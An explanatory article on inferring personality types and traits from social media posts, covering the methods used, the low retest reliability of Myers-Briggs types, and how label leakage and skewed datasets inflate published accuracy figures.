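# Risks of inferring personality from social media text

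## How software infers personality from posts

Personality inference means estimating someone's personality from something other than a personality questionnaire, such as their online posts. Typically, a program takes in a forum user's last fifty posts and returns either four letters, such as "INTJ", or a score for each of five traits. The user has answered no questions and may not know that anyone ran the program. The figure of fifty comes from a dataset that many researchers use, which covers about 8,600 members of the Personality Cafe forum and appeared in 2017 on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *machine learning approach to personality type prediction* describes the dataset's two columns, which hold each person's type and fifty of their posts.

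### Types, traits and the "right answer"

The four letters come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that classifies people as extraverted or introverted (E or I), sensing or intuitive (S or N, roughly whether they focus on concrete facts or patterns), thinking or feeling (T or F, whether they decide by logic or values), and judging or perceiving (J or P, whether they prefer settled plans or open options). One letter from each pair gives one of sixteen types. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers devised the questionnaire during the Second World War from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. It remains popular with companies and online communities, although psychologists have long criticised it as a measure of personality.

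Most academic research uses the Big Five instead. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes the five traits as openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organisation, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy, cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). The model grew out of the idea that a language will acquire words for the most important differences between people. According to *Latent human traits in the language of social media* (Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues, 2018), an early list held 18,000 such words. Participants rated themselves on these words, and psychologists used a statistical method called factor analysis to group ratings that rose and fell together. Different analyses found between three and sixteen groups, but the same five recurred, with some exceptions, across questionnaires,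 cultures and periods.

A type places a person in a category, while a trait gives the person a position on a continuous scale. Suppose three people score 49, 51 and 95 out of 100 on extraversion, and a type system divides the scale at 50. The people at 49 and 51 get opposite letters although they are almost alike, while the people at 51 and 95 get the same letter. This matters because most people sit near the middle of most traits (Gjurković, 2025, *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*). The Myers-Briggs letter pairs overlap with four of the Big Five traits: E/I corresponds to extraversion, S/N to openness, T/F to agreeableness and J/P to conscientiousness. The fifth trait, neuroticism, has no counterpart.

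To build such software, researchers need examples labelled with the right answer. Because nobody can look up a person's true personality, they use a self-reported label, meaning the type or score that a user states or obtains from a questionnaire. Some labels come from a full questionnaire given by the researchers, and others from what users say about themselves in public. MBTI types are easy to collect from public posts because, as *Self-Reported Myers-Briggs Personality Types on Twitter* explains, the four-letter codes belong only to this questionnaire, and a simple text search finds the people who mention them. On Reddit, Gjurković collected types from "flairs", the short tags that users display beside their names in a discussion group. He discarded ambiguous tags such as "ENXJ" and users whose tags contradicted each other. But many people who state a type online have never taken the official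 test; they took a free quiz or recognised themselves in a description. When a study reports that software got someone's personality right, it means that the output matched such a label.

### From posts to a label

*Personality Traits on Twitter* (Plank and Hovy, 2015) describes a complete system that was built in a week and shows each step of the process in a simple form.

The researchers searched Twitter for each of the sixteen Myers-Briggs codes together with the word "Briggs" and checked the results by hand. They dropped tweets that named more than one type, which typically came from bots, people discussing somebody else, or people whose type had changed. This left 1,500 users, and the researchers downloaded between 100 and 2,000 recent tweets from each, 1.2 million in all.

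Plank and Hovy then cleaned the text with a program that split the tweets into words and replaced every link, hashtag and username with a placeholder. They also removed all tweets that mentioned a personality type, because a phrase such as "as an INTJ" can reveal the label the model is supposed to predict, a fault known as label leakage. Cleaning can also exclude groups of people from the data used to train a model. Kulkarni and colleagues, who worked with Facebook posts, left out users who had written fewer than 1,000 words, users over 65 and users who said they lived outside the United States.

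The classifier, the part of the program that picks a category, works on numbers, so the next step is to turn the text into features, which are numerical descriptions of it. Plank and Hovy listed the words and the two- and three-word sequences in the tweets, then gave each user a 1 for every one they had used and a 0 for the rest. They added the user's gender and some counts, such as the number of followers. This produced a long row of numbers for each user, called a vector. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (Lyu and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual design of such systems as "posts → user vector → labels".

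Training connects the numbers to the labels. Plank and Hovy used logistic regression, a method that gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a user has, adds a constant, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels of the known users as well as possible. The features that pointed most consistently to extraverts included "mom", "travel" and "join", while "writing", "favorite" and "stars" pointed to introverts. The method can use such a link without a psychological reason for it, as long as the link holds in the data.

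Suppose, using invented weights, that the constant is −0.6, "mom" adds 0.9 and "writing" subtracts 0.4. For a user who has written both words, *z* is −0.1 and the probability of extraversion is 0.475. Because this is below one half, the program returns an I, as it would for a user with a probability of 0.05. Four such classifiers, one per pair, produce the four letters. For the Big Five, a similar model can return a number on each scale, which avoids the cutoff.

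### How researchers check the output

Researchers test a model on users whose posts they did not use to train it. Plank and Hovy, for example, divided their data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If five people have questionnaire scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on extraversion and a program gives them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, *r* is 0.8. If the program had instead given everyone exactly one point too few, *r* would be 1, because correlation ignores a constant error. Gjurković compared MBTI and Big Five results among Reddit users who had reported both. Introversion on the MBTI correlated at about −0.75 with extraversion on the Big Five, meaning that people who scored high on one tended to score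 low on the other. A preference for thinking on the MBTI had almost no correlation with openness on the Big Five.

The majority baseline is the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common class. In MBTI9k, Gjurković's collection of Reddit users with a stated type, about 87 percent are intuitive, so a program that labeled everyone intuitive without reading any posts would be right about 87 percent of the time. Among the American public, only about 27 percent are intuitive by an estimate Gjurković cites, and the same program's accuracy would fall to that level. An accuracy figure means little without this baseline. Di Cursi and colleagues recommend looking at each class separately, which would show that the program gets every intuitive user right and every sensing user wrong.

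Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) examined it in two ways, by running the same request on the same posts ten times and by comparing the results for one year of a person's posts with those for the year before. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure, or predicts what it is used to predict. A program that scored extraversion by counting the letters in a person's name would be perfectly reliable, since the count never changes, but would have no validity.

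Studies of personality inference usually test validity by comparing the software's output with questionnaire results. This comparison does not show whether the output predicts job performance, which is a separate form of validity and the one an employer would need.

### Word counts, neural networks and prompts

The oldest approach counts words. Before social media, psychologists applied it to diaries and student essays with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories that human judges chose in advance. A category for the body, for instance, might include "nose", "hips" and "skin". In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) instead drew their vocabulary from the data. They took the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had also completed personality tests, and correlated some 24,500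 words and phrases and 500 automatically derived topics with each trait. People high in neuroticism used "sick of" and "depressed" more often, and introverts wrote more about anime and manga.

Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app on which users took personality tests and could agree to share their status updates for research. More than four million people used it, according to *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, a study of gender and language that also used its data. The app supplied data for much of the research of the 2010s, but researchers lost access to it in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political profiling with Facebook data. Researchers could also get personality labels from Twitter, and later Reddit, without an app.

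Word counts ignore context. Schwartz and colleagues repeat the example of "crude", which is negative in a student essay but neutral in a report about crude oil. The next generation of software uses neural networks that represent a word differently depending on the words around it. The best known of these networks, BERT, is first pre-trained on a large body of general text, where it has to fill in hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on posts from labelled users, which shifts the network's internal weights towards the personality task. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates this phase to about 2020 to 2022.

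Fine-tuning removed the need to choose features by hand, but it still required labelled users, programming skill and computing power. Labelled users are scarce, so some recent work tries to get more information from each one. Lyu and Zhang, for example, have a large language model play the part of each training user and fill in a personality questionnaire based on that user's posts and known type. They then train their own model to predict those answers as a step towards predicting the type.

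In zero-shot prompting, the user asks a general-purpose language model for a judgment without giving it labelled examples or training it for the task. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They took the 200 most recent status updates of each of 1,000 myPersonality users and gave them to the model in batches of 20. The prompt began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" and asked for only numbers from 1 to 5. They ran each request three times and averaged the scores. Marengo and colleagues used a longer prompt, which described the high and low end of each trait, listed a year of a person's Facebook activity and asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

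The wording of a prompt can unintentionally change the question being asked. In one of the prompts they tested, Di Cursi and colleagues told the model, "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person," but they compared its answers with labels that describe the person.

Peters and Matz needed questionnaire scores only to check how accurate the ratings were. Someone can paste a stranger's posts into a chatbot and get a result without those scores, any code or any knowledge of psychology, but has no way to check it. This ease of use is the largest practical change from the earlier methods, which a person without training could hardly have used.

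### Who uses the results, and where harm can enter

Researchers use personality inference to study large groups of people who would never all complete a questionnaire. Developers also hope to use it. Lyu and Zhang name personalised recommendation, mental-health assessment and career development as applications, and Peters and Matz add products and services adapted to the individual. Some people try it on themselves. Gjurković found Reddit users posting results from Apply Magic Sauce and IBM's Watson Personality Insights, two services that predicted traits from text, and had to exclude those results so that the predictions would not be treated as correct answers for another program. Di Cursi and colleagues list hiring, healthcare, justice, advertising and politics as areas where misuse could do damage, but they do not record actual cases.

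Harm can begin when someone collects posts without their writers' consent, or when a personality label is wrong before training starts. During training, a model can learn a different signal from the intended one. Gjurković explains that if all the users high in openness in a dataset were men, a model could score openness by detecting talk of sports and cars, and would then misjudge women who are just as open. The software can also report a near-even probability as a definite letter. A recruiter, a prospective partner or a stranger who sees only that letter cannot tell how uncertain the result was, and the person it describes may never learn that there was a result to dispute.

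## What a Myers-Briggs type measures

If people retook the official Myers-Briggs questionnaire after a few weeks, about half would get a different four-letter type. A program that correctly predicted everyone's first result from their posts would therefore be wrong about roughly half of them if the same predictions were checked against the second result. Better software cannot remove this error, because it comes from the label that the software predicts.

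### From answers to letters

The official questionnaire gives a continuous score for each pair of letters and divides it at the midpoint. Form M, the standard American version from 1998 until 2018, had 93 questions, and 21 of them dealt with extraversion and introversion. Someone who answers those 21 almost evenly can cross the midpoint by changing one or two answers. An INTJ then becomes an ENTJ and reads a different description.

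The score also yields a "preference clarity index" from 1 to 30, where 1 to 5 counts as slight and 26 to 30 as very clear. According to the Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Instrument*, type theory does not measure how much of a preference a person has. On that view, a low index means only that the answers give weak grounds for either letter. The label "INTJ" in a profile does not include the index.

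The publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, expects the questionnaire to get some letters wrong, so it adds a step to catch them. People read about the preferences, compare descriptions and choose their own "best-fit" type. *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009) reports on 8,836 people who did this online. About 73 percent chose the same four letters the questionnaire had given them. Everyone saw their letters before making the final choice, which probably raised the agreement. People who changed a letter had an average clarity index of about 7 on that scale, compared with 12 to 15 for those who kept it. In this group, choosing a best-fit type raised the number of INTJs from 449 to 698 and lowered the number of INTPs from 606 to 392.

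The company advises against giving anyone the four letters without this step. Programs that infer a type from posts normally leave it out.

### How often the type changes

The most detailed retest figures come from the test's publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company. *United States (North American English) Supplement to the MBTI Manual* (Schaubhut, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 236 Americans who took the current version twice, at most 15 weeks apart. Of these, 51 percent kept all four letters, 39 percent kept three, 9 percent kept two and 2 percent kept one. The company also reports that just over half of the roughly 1,700 adults in its international sample kept their type over the same interval.

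Older studies of earlier versions had similar results. EBSCO's reference entry *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* cites a 1996 study in which 50 percent of people kept their type when tested twice within nine months. David Pittenger, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the questionnaire, wrote in 2005 that half of the participants changed at least one letter of their type over five weeks (quoted in Moffa, *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*).

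If people's personalities were changing, more of them should get a new type after nine months than after five weeks. The similar figures suggest that much of the change is measurement error. A comparison with no time gap supports this. The 3,578 people in the 2018 American sample answered one form that contained the questions from both the old and the new version, and 19 percent of them got different types on the two versions.

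### The arithmetic of a cut scale

Modest measurement error is enough to produce these results. Let *r* be the reliability of a scale, here the correlation between people's first and second scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the cut falls at the median, the chance of getting the same letter twice is

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This probability is one half when *r* = 0, the same as a coin toss, and 1 when *r* = 1. The formula can be derived by writing the first score as *X* and the second as *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)·*Z*, where *Z* is noise unrelated to *X*. On a plane, the points (*X*, *Z*) are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The directions in which both scores are above the median fill an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and those in which both are below it fill an equal angle. Adding the two angles and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives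 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

For *r* = 0.85, a good reliability for a personality scale, arcsin(*r*) is 1.016 and *P* is about 82 percent. If the four scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is 0.823 to the fourth power, or about 46 percent. The American retest allows a check:

| Letter pair | Retest correlation | Same letter, by the formula | Same letter, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
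| E/I | 0.88 | 84% | 87% |
| S/N | 0.87 | 84% | 86% |
| T/F | 0.87 | 84% | 82% |
| J/P | 0.85 | 82% | 84% |
| All four | – | 48% | 51% |

The assumptions do not hold exactly. In the full American sample, 69 percent of people scored as sensing, so the S/N cutoff is well away from the median, and fewer people score close to it. The S/N and J/P scores also correlate at 0.48, so the scales are not independent. The estimate still holds despite both problems, and multiplying the four observed rates gives almost exactly the observed 51 percent.

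The chance of getting the other letter on a retest depends on how far the first score lies from the cut. With *r* = 0.85, the chance is 44 percent for someone a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) away, 5 percent at one standard deviation, and below one in a thousand at two. The 38 percent of people who lie within half a standard deviation of the median each have at least a 21 percent chance of switching.

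The result changes considerably with other reliability figures. The 2009 supplement cites correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 over four weeks, which by the same formula imply that about 66 percent of people would keep their type. It also reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.73 for 409 people who took the questionnaire twice, from less than a week to more than four years apart. These correlations imply that only about a third would keep all four letters.

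The formula also limits how accurate a text model can be. Suppose a model could perfectly predict each person's average score over many sittings. That average correlates with the score from any single sitting at √*r*, which is 0.92 when *r* is 0.85. The model would match 87 percent of single letters and about 58 percent of whole types. A program that does much better than this against questionnaire results is probably benefiting from something else, such as label leakage.

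The Myers-Briggs Company accepts that about half of people get the same type on a retest, but disputes what this means. It points out that 90 percent of people keep at least three letters, that the letter that changes is usually the least clear one, and that half is eight times the 6.25 percent expected from random placement into sixteen types. The last comparison slightly overstates the improvement over chance, because some types are much more common than others. Two unrelated results in the American sample would match about 9 percent of the time, so the observed rate is about six times chance. For someone who has only the four letters, the odds are still close to even that a second sitting would have produced a different code.

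### Sixteen kinds of people, or four scales

If extraverts and introverts were two separate kinds of people, their scores should form two groups with few people in between. Pittenger wrote in 2005 that this pattern was "conspicuously absent". *Typological Approaches to Personality*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes such two-peaked distributions as quite rare.

A single hump in the scores does not rule out two separate groups, because two bell curves of equal size and spread merge into one hump when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. But groups that close overlap so much that, even at two standard deviations, a cut halfway between them would put about 16 percent of people in the wrong group.

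Johnson (2016), in *Are Scores on the MBTI Totally Meaningless?*, defends the questionnaire on the publisher's website. He argues that type theory does not depend on how scores are distributed, and cites John Holland's six vocational types as a successful type theory. People can resemble a type to different degrees. But he also writes that "no personality inventory is reliable enough to sort people into 16 type categories", and he recommends reporting continuous scores. His defence therefore supports the scales but not the four-letter code, which most text models predict.

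The evidence for the scales is fairly good. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 193 studies of Form M, with 57,170 participants in total. Internal consistency, which measures how well the questions on one scale agree with each other, ranged from 0.845 to 0.921, well above the usual minimum of 0.70. The scales also agreed with similar scales on six other questionnaires. However, internal consistency does not show whether a person's scores stay the same over time, and the review included no retest studies from outside the publisher's manual.

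The Myers-Briggs scales compare well with the Big Five scales in stability. The 2009 supplement lists three-month retest correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 for the NEO-FFI, a short Big Five questionnaire. If someone split its scores for extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness at the median to make a four-letter code, only about 39 percent of people would get the same code on a retest, by the formula above.

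Pittenger's objections go beyond reliability. *The Utility of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Pittenger, 1993) reviewed the literature and found too little evidence for the theory or for the claims about the test's usefulness. Elsewhere that year, Pittenger cited an analysis in which the MBTI left 83 percent of the differences among a group of students unexplained. He also noted that ESTJs made up 12 percent of both elementary school teachers and the general population, so the type did not distinguish these teachers from other people.

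The publisher has answered with several kinds of evidence, including a factor analysis of 10,000 people's answers by Schaubhut and colleagues in the 2009 supplement. The questions fell into the four expected groups, though the researchers had set the number of groups at four in advance. The result supports four scales but doesn't show that there are sixteen types.

Another company study tested the complaint that type descriptions are like horoscopes, which anyone can agree with. The 1,886 participants rated several descriptions, and for all sixteen types the matching description got the highest average rating. This counts against the horoscope comparison, but it is weak evidence of validity, because people who have just reported on a questionnaire that they like being around others will naturally recognise themselves in a description of someone who does.

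Evidence from other people's judgments avoids that circularity. In another study that The Myers-Briggs Company cites, students rated imaginary managers of each type, and the researchers compared these ratings with colleagues' ratings of 4,450 real managers of known type. The ratings agreed when the types matched and disagreed when they were opposite. These are averages over many managers, so they do not show how well a type describes any one of them.

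### The overlap with the Big Five

The strongest support for the scales is their correlation with a rival model, the Big Five. In a white paper for the test's publisher, Justin Arneson combined seven samples totaling 2,243 people. Ignoring plus and minus signs, E/I correlated at 0.79 with extraversion, S/N at 0.65 with openness, J/P at 0.53 with conscientiousness and T/F at 0.42 with agreeableness. These figures are corrected for measurement error, so the correlations between raw scores are lower.

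Critics take the overlap to mean that the MBTI is a rougher version of the Big Five without neuroticism. The company replies that anyone who says the MBTI has no validity may have to say the same of the Big Five. Johnson argues that because the Big Five traits predict important life outcomes, MBTI scores can too.

That argument is sound for extraversion and much weaker for agreeableness. E/I shares 62 percent of its variation with extraversion, but T/F shares only 18 percent with agreeableness (both figures are squared correlations). A finding about agreeable people may therefore not hold for "feeling" types.

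Reducing each score to a letter weakens the link further. Splitting a normally distributed score at the median multiplies its correlation with any other variable by √(2/π), or about 0.80, provided the relation is linear. The correlation of 0.79 between E/I and extraversion falls to 0.63 when only the letter is kept. A text model trained on the letters learns from this less informative measure, even when the questionnaire recorded the full score.

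### The publisher's rule on hiring

The Myers-Briggs Company says employers should not use the MBTI to choose staff, place them in jobs or decide who joins a team. After an HBO Max documentary linked the questionnaire to recruitment, the company replied that it considers any such use unethical. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *MBTI Code of Ethics* likewise forbids practitioners to screen job applicants with the results, and tells them not to steer anyone towards or away from a career or a personal relationship on the basis of type alone.

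The company gives practical reasons. Applicants can easily see what each question measures and choose the answers they think the employer wants, and the questionnaire has no scale for detecting this. It measures preferences rather than skills, and an introvert may be an excellent public speaker. The best-fit step lets people pick their own type, which makes no sense in a selection test. The company also says it has no validity data for recruitment, because the questionnaire was never meant to predict job performance.

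Inferring an applicant's type from old posts written for friends avoids only the problem of answers meant to impress an employer. The type still describes preferences rather than skills, and there is no evidence that it predicts performance. The applicant also loses the chance to say that the type is wrong.

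## Why published MBTI accuracy is misleading

*From Post To Personality* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system, PostToPersonality, predicts single Myers-Briggs letters with 89 to 95 percent accuracy, which is among the highest published. That result comes from the PersonalityCafe data on Kaggle, which covers 8,675 users. When other researchers tried to predict types from ordinary Twitter accounts, they got the whole four-letter type right about one time in five. Most of that gap seems to come from the data.

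### How PostToPersonality works

The system uses two language models. A small one, which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on users whose MBTI type was known, reads a person's posts and writes a short assessment of their personality. The program then searches a database of training users and retrieves the five with the most similar posts and assessments, along with their types. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, predicts the person's four-letter type from the posts, the assessment and those five labelled examples.

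Some types are rare on the forum, so the researchers also created artificial training examples for every type except INFP, the most common one. They trained on 60 percent of the users, tuned on 20 percent and tested on the rest. Without the search, accuracy fell by 9 points on N/S and by 6 to 10 points on the other three letter pairs.

The full system was right on 93.2 percent of users for E/I, 94.8 percent for S/N, 93.1 percent for T/F and 88.6 percent for J/P. If errors on the four letters are independent, multiplying these figures gives about 73 percent accuracy for the whole type. The true figure could be as low as 70 percent if the errors fall on different people, or as high as 89 percent if they fall on the same people.

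Even 73 percent is suspiciously high. Because people's types can change when they retake a questionnaire, even a perfect model would match only about 58 percent of the full four-letter types that a good questionnaire assigns. This limit does not apply exactly to forum members, who may keep reporting the same type even if a retest would give them a different one, but a result 15 points above it still needs an explanation.

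### Type names in the posts

Members of PersonalityCafe, a forum about personality types, constantly mention their own types. Ma and colleagues say they cleaned the posts by converting the text to lower case, reducing words to their base forms, and removing common words, special characters and links. They do not mention deleting type names.

The paper's appendix prints the posts of two test users. One, labeled INTJ, mentions a time "before I knew I was an INTJ". The appendix shows the text before cleaning, but none of the listed cleaning steps would have removed that word. The system still predicted INFP, apparently because the posts contain many references to art and painting. A leaked label makes a correct prediction easier but does not guarantee one.

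*Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used the same data but removed every word that matched a personality label. Both studies tested XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, so comparing its scores gives an indirect check.

The comparison needs a measure called F1. For one letter, precision is the share of the program's guesses of that letter that are right, and recall is the share of people with that letter whom the program finds. F1 combines them:

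F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two letters in a pair, so a program that ignores the rarer letter scores badly. After deleting type names, Yang and colleagues got an average macro-F1 of 63 with XGBoost. Ma and colleagues' XGBoost results convert to about 81 on the same measure. The two teams also used different features and tuned XGBoost differently, so leakage may not account for the whole 18-point gap.

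The conversion also casts doubt on the 20-point F1 lead that Ma and colleagues report for their system, PostToPersonality, over the next best. The lead seems to come from comparing two different measures. XGBoost's F1 scores are consistent with its accuracy only if they were calculated for the rarer letter in each pair alone, but PostToPersonality's F1 of 92 on E/I is too high to have been calculated that way. In accuracy, PostToPersonality beats XGBoost by 4 to 9 points.

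*Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) gives the best estimate of how common leakage is. It introduces MBTIBench, a small, hand-checked test set drawn from the three datasets that most studies use: the Kaggle data, PANDORA (9,067 Reddit users with a stated type) and the 1,500 Twitter users whom Plank and Hovy collected. The paper reports leakage in 31 percent of the Kaggle material, 17 percent of PANDORA and under 1 percent of the Twitter data, from which Plank and Hovy had already removed tweets that named a type. These percentages probably count passages of text rather than users, because the unrounded Kaggle figure, 31.21 percent, doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 96 Kaggle users.

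Deleting the sixteen codes does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues distinguish direct mentions, such as "ENFP" or "introverted", from type-theory jargon and from results of other personality tests. Forum members write "Te" for extraverted thinking, for example, and some post their Big Five scores. A filter for only the sixteen codes would also miss two terms used by the other user in Ma and colleagues' appendix, an ENTP, who considers settling on "EXTP" and describes a television character as "a Pe-dom", meaning someone whose dominant function is extraverted perceiving.

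### Guessing the common letter

Introverted and intuitive people are heavily overrepresented in all three datasets. The table shows how often a program would be right on the usual test splits if it ignored the posts and always guessed the more common letter.

| Letter pair | Kaggle, always guessing | PANDORA, always guessing | Twitter, always guessing | PostToPersonality on Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
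| E/I | 77% (I) | 79% (I) | 63% (I) | 93% |
| S/N | 86% (N) | 88% (N) | 78% (N) | 95% |
| T/F | 55% (F) | 65% (T) | 57% (F) | 93% |
| J/P | 62% (P) | 58% (P) | 63% (J) | 89% |

On the Kaggle data, a program that called everyone an INFP would get about 23 percent of whole types right if the letters were independent. Even a model with 86 percent accuracy on S/N may have learned nothing. DeBERTa, one of the neural networks that Ma and colleagues used for comparison, scored 86.2 percent on that pair.

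Class imbalance alone does not explain PostToPersonality's results. On thinking/feeling, where always guessing the more common type would be right 55 percent of the time, it scored 93 percent. The system detected something in the posts, but it is unclear how much of that was personality and how much was people discussing their MBTI types.

Macro-F1 shows when a model does no better than guessing. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a support vector machine, another standard classifier, was trained on thousands of users and had a macro-F1 of 46.92 on S/N in PANDORA. A program that always answered N would have scored 46.93.

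Macro-F1 helps only if researchers apply it consistently. Lyu and Zhang, whose system has a language model fill in questionnaires for users, report an average macro-F1 of 91.7 on the Kaggle data, including 95.9 on S/N. Without the questionnaire answers, their system scored 42 on E/I, slightly worse than always answering I, but 92 on S/N, where a similar model in the same paper scored only 58. Always answering N on their test split gives an F1 of 92.5 for the letter N alone, so the S/N column may show the F1 for N instead of the average for both letters. If so, the system's advantage on S/N is much smaller than it appears.

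### People who talk about their type

A model trained on PersonalityCafe posts can avoid leakage, beat the majority baseline and still fail on people outside the forum. Members chose to join a forum about personality, they know the type descriptions well, and some may write to fit them. In one post in Ma and colleagues' appendix, the writer complains of people "trying to fit into the stereotype of the NT". Where that happens, the label has shaped the text, and the model learns how people write when they think of themselves as a type.

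The mix of types affects a program's accuracy even when the program does more than guess. A program that recognises 98 percent of intuitive people and 60 percent of sensing people would be right about 93 percent of the time on the Kaggle data, but only about 70 percent of the time among the American public.

MBTI type is harder to predict from Reddit posts than from forum posts. Yang and colleagues deleted type names from both datasets, then trained and tested the same model designs on each. Their own system had an average macro-F1 of 70.9 on the Kaggle forum data and 59.0 on PANDORA, the Reddit data. Always guessing the more common label would score about 41 and 42, so the system's advantage over guessing fell from 30 points to 17, even though the Reddit users had also chosen to display their type.

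Watt, Mitchell and Tuke (2023), in *Personality Profiling*, studied a much larger and more ordinary group. They searched Twitter for people who gave a type in their username or biography, or tweeted a phrase such as "I am an INTJ", and found 68,958. Hand checks of 2,000 accounts showed that the search had misread only 2 to 3 percent of these statements. For the prediction, they kept only accounts that had more than 100 tweets, mostly in English, mentioned only one type and were unlikely to be bots.

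They described each account with 866 numbers, including word counts, emotional tone, follower counts and the output of a BERT model, and tried four standard classifiers. The results for whole types were:

| Method | All four letters right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.25% | 31.25% |
| Always the most common letters | 15.31% | 54.54% |
| Logistic regression | 20.82% | 60.43% |
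| Support vector machine | 20.95% | 60.25% |

The best model beat the majority baseline by 5.64 percentage points. Watt and colleagues call this improvement reasonable and statistically significant, but add that the standard models mostly exploit the imbalance between common and rare letters. When they made both letters of each pair equally common in the training data, the support vector machine identified more people with rare letters, but its accuracy on whole types fell to 13.56 percent, below the baseline.

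The tweets still contain some information about MBTI type. Given two users with opposite letters, the best model ranked them correctly about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. Some of the clues make sense. For example, words about time and certainty pointed to judging types, who are supposed to like plans. Other clues probably reflect what a group of users happened to be discussing. The rocket emoji was among the twelve strongest emoji clues for all four letter pairs, but it appeared mainly in tweets about cryptocurrency, so its link to type could disappear when the topic goes out of fashion.

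The clearest comparison between the forum and Twitter uses logistic regression, the simple method that Plank and Hovy also used. In Ma and colleagues' test on PersonalityCafe, it got between 81 and 90 percent of single letters right, which multiplies to about 53 percent of whole types. In Watt and colleagues' test on Twitter, it got 21 percent of whole types right. The inputs differed, but a better algorithm can't explain the gap. Watt and colleagues also didn't clean their data unusually strictly. They deleted type names before counting words but gave BERT the raw tweets, so leakage may have raised even their 21 percent slightly.

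Other studies of Twitter found the same weakness. *How to Obtain Reliable Labels for MBTI Classification from Texts?* (Štajner and Yenikent, 2021) reports that Plank and Hovy's best models beat the majority baseline only on E/I and T/F. A later team collected tweets in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish, and in most of these languages their models also beat the baseline only on those two pairs.

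### What MBTIBench found

The studies so far all rely on the types that users state, which Li and colleagues questioned. For MBTIBench, they took six users of each type from the test portion of each of the Kaggle, PANDORA and Twitter datasets. PANDORA had only four ESFJs, so the total was 286. They removed leaked labels, links and garbled text by hand.

Three annotators with degrees in English, trained under the guidance of psychologists, then read each person's posts without relying on the stated type. They chose one of four answers for each letter pair, which for extraversion and introversion were clearly extraverted, slightly extraverted, slightly introverted and clearly introverted. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

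The researchers combined the three answers into a "soft label" between 0 and 1, giving less weight to annotators whose answers on a given letter were less reliable. The label was 1 if all three annotators called someone clearly extraverted, and 0.33 if two said slightly introverted and one said slightly extraverted. More people fell towards the middle of the scale than at the ends, which is consistent with other personality research.

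Li and colleagues concluded that 29.58 percent of the self-reported labels were incorrect, but it is unclear whether this is a percentage of people or of letters. Their rate for the Kaggle users, 29.17 percent, fits both 28 of 96 people and 112 of 384 letters. The difference matters because, if these are percentages of people, the annotators agreed with the users on somewhere between 71 and 93 percent of letters.

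They then asked six language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, to place each person on the scale, using four kinds of prompt. They compared each model's error with the error from giving everyone the average label. Across the four letter pairs, this made 96 comparisons. The models had a lower root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors heavily, in only 12 comparisons, and a lower average size of error in 26. They never did better than the average label on J/P. The paper's text and table give different numbers for one of these comparisons, but the model does worse in both.

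This test is harsher than it looks because the average comes from the annotators' own labels, which the models had not seen. A model could rank people in roughly the right order and still do worse than the average because its scores were too extreme, as many of these models' scores were. When the researchers asked the models to choose between two letters instead, GPT-4o did best, getting 66.7 percent of letters right on average, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Multiplying its accuracies for the four letters gives an estimate of about 20 percent for getting the whole type right.

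Lyu and Zhang report that GPT-4o, without any examples or training, achieved an average macro-F1 of 80 on the test set from the original Kaggle data. It scored 61 on MBTIBench with a similar kind of prompt. GPT-4o had not trained on the labels for this task in either case, so it could not have learned one forum's habits from them. Leaked type names could explain much of the difference, though MBTIBench also has a different mix of users, new labels, and shortened versions of long posts.

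### Whose answer is right?

Calling 29 percent of the labels incorrect assumes that a reader of someone's posts knows the writer's type better than the writer does. The annotators could only judge how a person came across in writing. Someone who dislikes parties but chats happily online may look extraverted to a reader and still be right to call themselves an introvert.

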